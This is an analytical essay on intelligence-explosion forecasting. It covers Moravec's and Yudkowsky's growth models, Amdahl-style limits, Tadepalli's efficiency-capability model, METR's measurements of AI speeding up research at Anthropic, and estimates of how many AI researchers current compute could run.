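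Solomonoff was less confident that computing would keep getting cheaper at all. The price had fallen steadily because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He could see a few more such changes coming, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

### Humans and computers together

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a simple way to model a gradual takeover of the research. Moravec wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed:

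V = e^W

The percentage growth rate of V therefore equals dW/dt, the rate at which researchers add knowledge. Moravec chose his units so that human researchers add knowledge at a rate of 1 and computers at a rate equal to their speed.

| Who does the research | Growth of knowledge | Speed of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t |
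| Humans and computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1) |

When humans do all the research, computing speed, V, grows exponentially, as in the usual Moore's law. When computers do all the research, V grows at a rate of V × V, so doubling the speed also doubles its percentage growth rate. When both work, V grows at a rate of V + V². The first term dominates while computers are slow, so progress looks exponential until they are fast enough for the second term to take over. In the last two cases, V becomes infinite at the singularity, which is set at t = 0, so t is negative before then.

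These equations also give the length of the last stage, which starts at research parity, when computers contribute as much as all human researchers and V is 1. One unit of Moravec's time is D/ln 2 years, or about 2.9 years if D is two. If computers work alone, V is 1 at t = −1 and becomes infinite one unit later. If humans and computers both work, V is 1 when e^(−t) is 2, which is ln 2 (about 0.69) units before V becomes infinite, or exactly D years.

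| Research after parity | Time to infinity | With D = 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| AIs alone, faster only after each full doubling | 2D | 4 years |
| AIs alone, improving continuously | D/ln 2 | 2.9 years |
| Humans and AIs, improving continuously | D | 2 years |

Yudkowsky's halving series takes longest because the AI researchers must finish a whole doubling before they get any faster. If they receive each small improvement as soon as it is made, they save about 1.1 years. Keeping the human researchers at work saves almost another year, because at parity the humans still do half of the research.

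The same equation shows how a gradual takeover would look in the hardware data. With D at two years, the doubling time at any moment is 2/(1 + V) years:

| Computers' research relative to humans' | Doubling time at that moment | Time left to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| one thousandth | 2.00 years | 20 years |
| one hundredth | 1.98 years | 13 years |
| one tenth | 1.8 years | 7 years |
| equal | 1 year | 2 years |
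| ten times | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |

Thirteen years before the singularity, the doubling time has shortened by only about a week, which nobody could detect in real data. Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for recent AI chips, for example, has a range of nearly a year. So a forecaster who sees a steady hardware trend cannot rule out a singularity thirteen years away, but has no evidence for one either. To date the singularity, the forecaster would have to know how much research a computer of a given speed can do, and so which real speed corresponds to V = 1. Moravec scaled the quantities to avoid such constants. He also assumed that slow computers contribute in proportion to their speed, although a computer without suitable software might contribute almost nothing.

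Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". The formula assumes that inventions are independent, so that each multiplies the effect of the rest. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same circuits, and a new manufacturing process might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together these would make computers eight times as powerful. But many inventions replace earlier ones or weaken their effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge also takes computing power.

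He therefore tried weaker assumptions, and was surprised at how weak they could be and still produce a singularity. It remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or even its fourth root. Making speed proportional to knowledge (V = W) gave only exponential growth, but V = W² produced a singularity again. V = W² could hold if the number of computers and the power of each both grew in proportion to knowledge. With humans also contributing, W is then tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Moravec found the cases between V = W and V = W² hard to solve, but they can be solved with Sandberg's equation, in which any power of W above 1 gives a singularity.

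These weaker assumptions explain the past less neatly, though. If V equals W² and human researchers add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows only with the square of time. Moore's law could then have held only if human research effort also grew a great deal. If research keeps getting harder, faster researchers will gain less from their speed.

### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers already use computers to design chips. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the blog where Yudkowsky was writing, argued in 2008 that the feedback loop had therefore been running for decades and had produced nothing faster than Moore's law. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that one could test this by changing the computers and seeing how much the rate of progress changes.

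Suppose Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't learn how the machines worked. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change little from 18 months; it might become 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. But if the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them think and work 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up by the same factor.

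In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former employee who had run the AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering group corrected the guess about the company. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in nearly direct proportion. Engineers had to simulate the physics of each smaller generation of circuits, because shrinking a design changed its behaviour in unpredictable ways. With computers from ten years ahead, they could have gone through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted that he had not known how heavily the engineers depended on simulation.

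The correction blurs the distinction between using computers and running on them but does not remove it. The same engineer reported that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so harder designs had used up the extra computing power. He also assumed that faster computers would not speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which relies on physical experiments. Moore's law thus resulted from better tools, harder problems and human minds working at a constant speed. Researchers running on faster computers would think faster, but their physical experiments would take as long as before.

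Yudkowsky's model can represent such limits. Let y be the number of years of work that the researchers have done, and let R(y) be the speed of computers after that much work. (This R is unrelated to Solomonoff's spending rate.) Researchers who run on those computers add years of work at the rate dy/dt = R(y). If R is the exponential of Moore's law, this becomes dy/dt = e^y, which is Moravec's case of computers alone. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and it goes to infinity at t = C.

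If human engineers would instead have been stuck for ten years before finding the next improvement, researchers running 64 times as fast would be stuck for eight weeks. If their hands and instruments slowed them more than their thinking did, R would have to measure the speed of robots and sensors.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show how strongly feedback can change a growth curve. It covers only faster minds, while he expected most of the effect to come from better-designed ones. Unlike Solomonoff's model, it also leaves out the option of running more researchers as computing gets cheaper.

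*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange that followed. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky used "recursion" in two senses. If the word means accelerating growth, we still have to find out whether faster researchers would produce it. If it means that several factors each help the next one to grow, many such loops exist without any acceleration. He also found the model "extremely stark" because it omits what even the simplest standard models of economic growth include, which is usually labour, capital and diminishing returns.

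Hanson had in mind the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set up a team to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

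Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Each improvement sped up the team's engineering a little, but not enough to produce the next improvement, and the engineers' minds stayed the same. The distinction is fair, but it depends on how strong a loop has to be. Hanson asked where the line between a "tremendous" and a "fractional" influence lay, and doubted that a definition from a simple model would carry over to realistic ones. Moravec's equations give a clear answer for a simple world, where the computers' share of the research determines the acceleration, but they provide no way to measure that share in a real laboratory.

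### What does the hardware trend depend on?

When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, in 2001, he asked about a chart of Moore's law. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical curve. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the old pace should continue once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would continue because superintelligent machines would develop the technologies it required. He also seemed to suggest that the work would get harder as fast as the machines got better at it.

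Kurzweil took the curve as given and expected researchers to become whatever was needed to keep progress on it. Yudkowsky argues instead that chips improve because engineers think, experiment and build, so the pace of improvement "should be a function of the engineers". Faster engineers should therefore push progress above the old curve.

Kurzweil's answer requires a coincidence. Going from the computing power of one brain to that of a billion takes about 30 doublings. If the researchers get twice as fast with each doubling and every doubling still takes the same time, each doubling must need twice as much work as the one before. The thirtieth would need about half a billion times as much work as the first. Research may well get harder, but there is no reason for it to start doing so at exactly this rate when AI systems take over. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Kurzweil was speaking off the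 cuff, and noted that Sandberg thought Kurzweil had since changed his position.

A more careful defender of measured trends could say that we have decades of data on chips and none on the "difficulty" of research or the "knowledge" of researchers. These are invented quantities, and someone who chose different ones could get a different forecast. Hanson defends a version of this view. People who plan a project in detail usually underestimate how long it will take, and they do better by asking how long similar projects took, a method psychologists call the outside view. Hanson also wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things," meaning that we should test new theories where we have plenty of data before we apply them to the distant future.

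Hanson used past changes in the economy's growth rate to forecast the next one. In figures that Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The first change made growth about 280 times faster, and the second 60 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own forecast, made in 2008, was a week to a month. He thought the next change might already be due, and would be well overdue in a century. His forecast uses no hardware threshold, but it rests on only a few past changes.

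Yudkowsky answered with an argument from economics. In the 1970s economists had data showing that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. The data came from a period when the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and the relationship shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that a measured relationship may fail when the conditions that produced it change, so predicting the effect of such a change requires a model of the underlying causes.

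Engineers with human brains produced all the data behind Moore's law, so each calendar year was also one year of experience for the engineers. The data therefore fit two rules equally well: computing power doubles every two calendar years, or it doubles every two years of researchers' work. More data of the same kind cannot show which rule is right. The rules make different predictions only when the researchers' speed changes, which is the case the forecast is about.

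Yudkowsky used an extreme example to show which rule is more plausible. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics would allow a mind to think a million times faster than ours. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If engineers who thought this fast still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, they would spend one and a half million years thinking about it. Even if experiments and factories slowed them down badly, it's hard to believe that their speed would make no difference.

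The outside view has trouble with this question because its answer depends on which past cases are used for comparison. Kurzweil compares the singularity with the history of computing, Hanson with the rise of farming and industry, and one participant in an online discussion with past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which came true. Each choice seems obvious to the person who makes it. Yudkowsky thinks the method works for Christmas shopping because this year's closely resembles last year's, but works much less well when the new case differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another.

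The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect faster progress once AI systems do the research, but it does not establish that the time per doubling would halve, or that the acceleration would continue for long. Yudkowsky conceded that his own predictions were vague and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He believed that researchers who could speed up their own thinking would improve computers substantially faster than people do. This is a weaker claim than the 36-month series, which he did not believe as a numerical forecast.

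## Does acceleration have to wait for human-level AI?

The rebuttal to dating the singularity from hardware trends is that human thinking sets the pace of research. While people do the research, computing power takes about as long to double as it has for decades, however fast their computers get. Acceleration begins only when AI systems replace the researchers, so a forecaster has to predict when that will happen instead of extending a chart of computing power.

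This is a strong argument against dates based on hardware alone, but it assumes that AI would replace researchers all at once. Research consists of many tasks, and AI systems could take over some of them years before they can do the whole job.

### Adding software to Moravec's equation

Moravec's equation for humans and computers working together leaves out software, but we can add it with one extra factor. Let s be the amount of research that the available software gets out of a computer of a given speed, and let U = s × V be the AI contribution to research as a multiple of the human contribution. Knowledge then grows at the rate:

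dW/dt = 1 + U

Progress runs 1 + U times as fast as it would with people alone, so the doubling time falls from D to D/(1 + U). If the software stays the same, U grows in step with computing speed:

dU/dt = (ln 2 ÷ D) × U × (1 + U)

Integrating from the present value of U to infinity gives the time left before the model's finite-time singularity:

time left = D × log2(1 + 1/U)

When D is two years, this gives the times already tabulated for Moravec's equation, from about 13 years when U is 0.01 to 3.3 months when U is 10. If no software can do any research, s and U are both zero however fast the computers are, so the time left is infinite and the rebuttal is right.

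Hardware still matters once the software exists. Suppose s stays at zero until the start of 2035, when someone writes a program that can do research. If the world's computers can then do a tenth as much research as its human researchers, the model reaches infinity near the end of 2041. If they can do ten times as much as the human researchers, it reaches infinity in the spring of 2035. The hardware trend affects how large U is when the software arrives, but we can't use it to predict when that will be.

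AI systems would also improve the software. If research raised s as fast as it raised V, U would double twice as often, and all the times the formula gives would halve. Research parity, where U is 1, would come one year instead of two before the infinity.

In this model, acceleration has no threshold, because any value of U above zero shortens the doubling time a little. But as in Moravec's original equation, the early effect is too small to notice in a chart of computing power. U takes almost five years to climb from 0.1 to 1, but under 21 months to go from 1 to 10.

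### Work that people still have to do

The formula adds AI research to human research as if the two were interchangeable. This works for a job like picking apples, where another picker always helps, but less well for research, because a project often has to wait for its slowest step.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about splitting a computation among many processors: the part that the machine cannot split limits the gain. Applied to research, Amdahl's law assumes that people must still do a share h of the work, in sequence with the rest and as slowly as before. If AI does everything else k times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

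speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

| Share of work left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| one tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| one hundredth | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people must do a tenth of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, however good the AI is at the rest, so U could never rise above 9. The doubling time would fall from two years to about two and a half months and stay there. Progress would be very fast but exponential again, with no date at which it became infinite. On this view, the human-level AI researcher matters a great deal, because only a system that can do all of the work removes the limit.

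The human share of the work need not stay at a tenth. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of work, but people reorganise their work when part of it becomes easy. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of ten ideas to test might have AI write the code for all ten and look at the results, if there are enough computers to run the experiments. AI systems also keep learning to do tasks that people had to do before. Once the human share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and full automation may never be necessary.

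### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out this condition in a model with a fixed stock of computers and a fixed number of human researchers. AI can do some research tasks, and people must do the others. Efficiency gains in AI let the same computers do more work on the tasks AI can already do, which is like adding researchers. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

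Acceleration requires AI to become both cheaper and more capable. If AI only gets cheaper, more and more automated work has to wait for the tasks left to people. If AI only gets more capable, a fixed number of computers has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research from the human tasks:

ceiling = L ÷ h^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If no such substitution is possible, σ is 0 and the ceiling is L/h. In that case, if only people can do a tenth of the tasks, research can reach ten times what people could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, it can reach about 370 times as much.

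So the tenfold limit depends heavily on the assumption that nothing can substitute for the human steps. Nobody knows σ for AI research. The figure of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, and studies of how well computing power can replace research labour have produced estimates from zero to well above one.

The model has an intelligence explosion if it passes two tests. When the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of AI has to more than double, and so does the ceiling set by human tasks. Both tests can use growth rates that people have measured:

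efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

Each ratio must be above 1. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so its ratio is only just above 1.

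Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete in half of attempts. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power, which Tadepalli's model holds fixed. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the work left to people.

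| Test | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. In 37% of the simulations only efficiency fell short, and in 7% only capability did. The result depends mostly on the growth rate of efficiency. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

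Estimates of that rate vary widely. The lowest that Tadepalli uses is about 9% a year, and the highest is more than threefold a year. Used alone, these would imply efficiency returns of about 0.1 and 1.4. The capability estimate is also shaky, because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and it uses 96 test tasks to represent all AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI can do has recently doubled even faster, about every 3.6 months. This strengthens the case only for the test that AI progress already seemed likely to pass.

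In Tadepalli's equations, people always do some share of the work, so AI never becomes a complete human-level researcher. Progress can still reach infinity at a finite date if the human share shrinks fast enough. If the model is roughly right, the strict form of the rebuttal is wrong. A forecaster would need to measure how quickly the human share is falling, and the arrival of human-level AI would matter less.

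### Is human level enough?

Kurzweil has raised the opposite doubt, that human-level AI might not speed up research at all. A hundred people chosen at random would make no progress if asked to advance AI research. The world already has billions of people, and only a tiny fraction contribute to the field, so an AI system that matched an average person would add little.

This is correct about average people, and is the reason to define the threshold as a skilled researcher. But it also points to a problem with U, which is that the formula measures all AI research on one scale, so enough weak researchers can make up for any lack of talent. Tadepalli objects to the same feature in standard growth models. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false,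 a million mediocre AI researchers may leave U close to zero for the tasks that matter most, and by Amdahl's law those tasks will limit the overall speedup.

Kurzweil's comparison to a hundred random people is less worrying for software, because a company needs only one AI system that is good at research and can then copy it. AI systems also have uneven abilities, so they don't pass through a stage of being average at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a broad overview by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), gives examples. AI systems working alone have found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem, and in some settings they are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

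An AI system can speed up research long before it matches a skilled researcher on every task, so we have to measure the speedup.

### Measuring the speed-up

The cleanest measurement of whether AI speeds up programming is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

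That trial's measurement of AI is out of date, but every survey since still has the problem that people misjudge their own speed. METR found the experiment hard to repeat. Its follow-up (METR, 2026) reported that developers had come to expect so much from AI that the study was missing the tasks where they thought it would help most. It was probably missing the most enthusiastic users too. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made recruitment harder. METR concluded that its new estimate was likely a lower bound on the real benefit. Controlled trials require some people to work without AI, which gets harder to arrange as AI gets more useful.

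Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on self-assessment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed its staff about how much more productive AI made them, and the answers suggested a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. The full title adds that its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were real. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the wording may have influenced the answers. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

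AI laboratories report that AI is rapidly taking over more of their work. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures collected by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI says it uses AI in almost every part of the company, including to train and evaluate new models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

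The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though. One guess, in a Redwood Research post, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considered what Anthropic's growing code output implies. If coding and other work must go together in fixed proportions, faster coding can't raise the amount of code by much, because the other work limits it. For example, a commenter noted that if the other work used to take half of people's time, the amount of code can at most double. A larger rise would mean that code can replace some of the other work, or that much of the new code adds little. Another commenter described a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

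Anthropic has since published a broader measure. Its researchers divided the development of its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By Amdahl's law, removing 26% of the work and changing nothing else would speed up progress by about 35%. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking what AI did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

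The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, staff, training compute and AI use. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using a combined index of benchmarks.

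Since then, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, and researchers at Anthropic described only early signs of this. So Anthropic's progress seems to have nearly doubled in speed before any AI system could do all of a researcher's work.

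The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too large. The test tasks are also well specified, unlike much real research. Readers can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published report to avoid helping competitors.

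It's also hard to tell how much of the change AI caused. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI systems did little research at the time, so a new training method can almost double the rate of progress without any feedback loop. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The 80% estimate is a judgement that METR called substantially uncertain.

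Taken at face value, METR's central figures imply that progress sped up by 90% and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. That would put U at about 0.7, meaning that AI contributes about 0.7 times as much as the human researchers, which is not far below research parity. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, which would put U at about 0.2 or 1.6 if AI's share of the acceleration were the same.

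At U = 0.7, the formula leaves 1.3 times the human-only doubling time before it reaches infinity. It would be a mistake to turn this into a date, because the two-year doubling time applies to computing power, not benchmark scores. More importantly, the formula assumes that AI's contribution will keep growing in proportion to the technology. If most of today's gain comes from helping people with work they still have to direct, that contribution could level off.

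### Has AI research passed the threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold close to research parity. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the difference. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company expressed less certainty in a private version of the document. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

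METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

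Progress can double in speed without the acceleration compounding. A one-time doubling, like the one that followed the move to reasoning models, puts a laboratory on a faster exponential curve. An explosion requires each gain to produce a further gain, even if the laboratory adds no staff or computers. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from AI were still too small to meet this condition, but that newer systems were likely approaching it.

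METR's later assessment makes that judgement more plausible but doesn't settle it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the leading laboratories have kept hiring people and buying computers, so we can't tell from their records how much of the acceleration would continue without the added people and computers.

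## How many human-level researchers could existing computers run?

Software that can do a researcher's whole job will first run on whatever computers exist when it is developed. If those computers are plentiful, the software's owner can run enough copies to form a huge workforce within days. AI researchers call such a surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

The overhang grows until the software arrives. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, a three-year delay in the software would mean 27 times as many AI researchers on the day it arrived. The hardware trend therefore affects how sudden the change is.

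The surplus can include computers now used for other work, because a company can reassign them. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it served customers. Some of the rest could run automated researchers, though they would also need computers for their experiments.

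The surplus could also shrink gradually. AI systems already do part of the research, and each task they take over uses some of the available computing power. A sudden jump requires the last missing abilities to arrive at about the same time. They haven't arrived yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models tested on the institute's own work met the institute's standard for an employee.

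### One company's computers

OpenAI's computers are the easiest to count, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power they use. Their power use grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the latest figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

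To make the conversion, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix that Nvidia was selling, and uses the power that each type draws to work out how many there are. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. On paper, one H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 low-precision (8-bit) operations per second.

About half of OpenAI's computers run models, and the other half do research and training. The half that runs models has a theoretical speed of 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second. Real programs run much slower because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI gets 5% to 30% of the theoretical speed when it runs models. At 10%, these computers would perform 1.7 × 10^20 operations per second.

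These figures are a year old. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026.

### Dividing by the brain

The older way to count AI researchers is to divide the usable computing power by an estimate of the brain's.

| Operations per second for one brain | Basis of the estimate | Researchers on OpenAI's computers |
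|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec's first retina estimate, scaled by neurons | 17 million |
| 10^14 | Moravec's later estimate, scaled by volume | 1.7 million |
| 10^15 | a common middle figure | 170,000 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 17,000 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's count of synapses and signals | 1,700 |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Moravec estimated how much computation a program needs to match the retina's results. Bostrom calculated how much signalling all the synapses could carry, whether or not a program would need to copy it. The inputs are also uncertain. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second, and if the average is one, his figure falls to about 2.5 × 10^15. But if a simulation had to follow the chemistry inside each cell, even 10^17 would be far too low.

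The middle figure shows roughly how the overhang has grown. If someone had written the software in 2005, Blue Gene/L could have run one researcher at about a quarter of human speed. Summit could have run about a hundred in 2018. By the end of 2025, the computers that OpenAI uses to run its models could have run 170,000. The comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat, because supercomputer rankings count operations that are more precise than the 8-bit ones used here.

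### Counting copies of a real model

The newer method starts from a model that exists:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second of human-speed thought)

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can stand in for them. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model scores close to that summer's leading closed models on many tests, and it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (a word or word fragment) it reads or writes. Each parameter in use takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 208 billion operations.

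Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 380 words per minute as the speed of human thought, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 per second. One copy of Kimi K3 thinking at this pace needs 208 billion × 8.3, or about 1.7 × 10^12 operations per second. OpenAI's usable 1.7 × 10^20 would therefore run about 100 million copies. Since the copies would run 24 hours a day, they would process as many tokens daily as 300 million people do in an eight-hour working day.

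This copy needs only about a sixth of Moravec's lowest figure for the brain. The brain estimates may be too high for this kind of work, or today's models may accomplish less with each token than a person does in the same time. Some evidence supports the second explanation. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, while a person thinks through about 30,000 in that time. An AI researcher that reasons at such length needs 3 to 33 times as much computing power to keep up with a human one.

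| Assumptions | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 million |
| Utilisation of 5% | 50 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | 300 million |
| Model uses ten times as many parameters per token | 10 million |
| Ten times as many tokens for the same work | 10 million |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens | 1 million |
| The same, with utilisation of 5% | 500,000 |

Uncertainty about OpenAI's chips matters little by comparison, since it only moves the first figure between about 70 and 125 million. The estimate depends most on the length of reasoning, which is also the input we know least about, because nobody has observed how many tokens a complete human-level researcher would use in a day.

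Memory could also limit the number of copies before arithmetic does. The worked example puts about 115 copies on each H100-equivalent, and each copy has to store the text it is working on and reread it from memory for every new token. For long projects, this could push utilisation below 5%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* therefore counts research agents by how fast chips can read their memory instead of by operations per second.

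### Published estimates

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. It used OpenAI's computing power and the number of ChatGPT messages to estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per human workday gives 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The 7 million figure combines the two approaches. Epoch AI also divided the same computers' operations per second by an estimate of 10^15 for the brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers.

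| Estimate | Computers counted | What one worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's, for running models, 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's, for running models, 2026 | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees* | the world's, early 2026 | 57.6 million output tokens a month | 6.8 million |
| *Compute as People* | Nvidia's installed chips, end of 2024 | half an hour of an H100 per hour of expert work | 8 million |

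Chan and colleagues took their 500,000-token figure from tests in which models worked on AI research problems for up to eight hours. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

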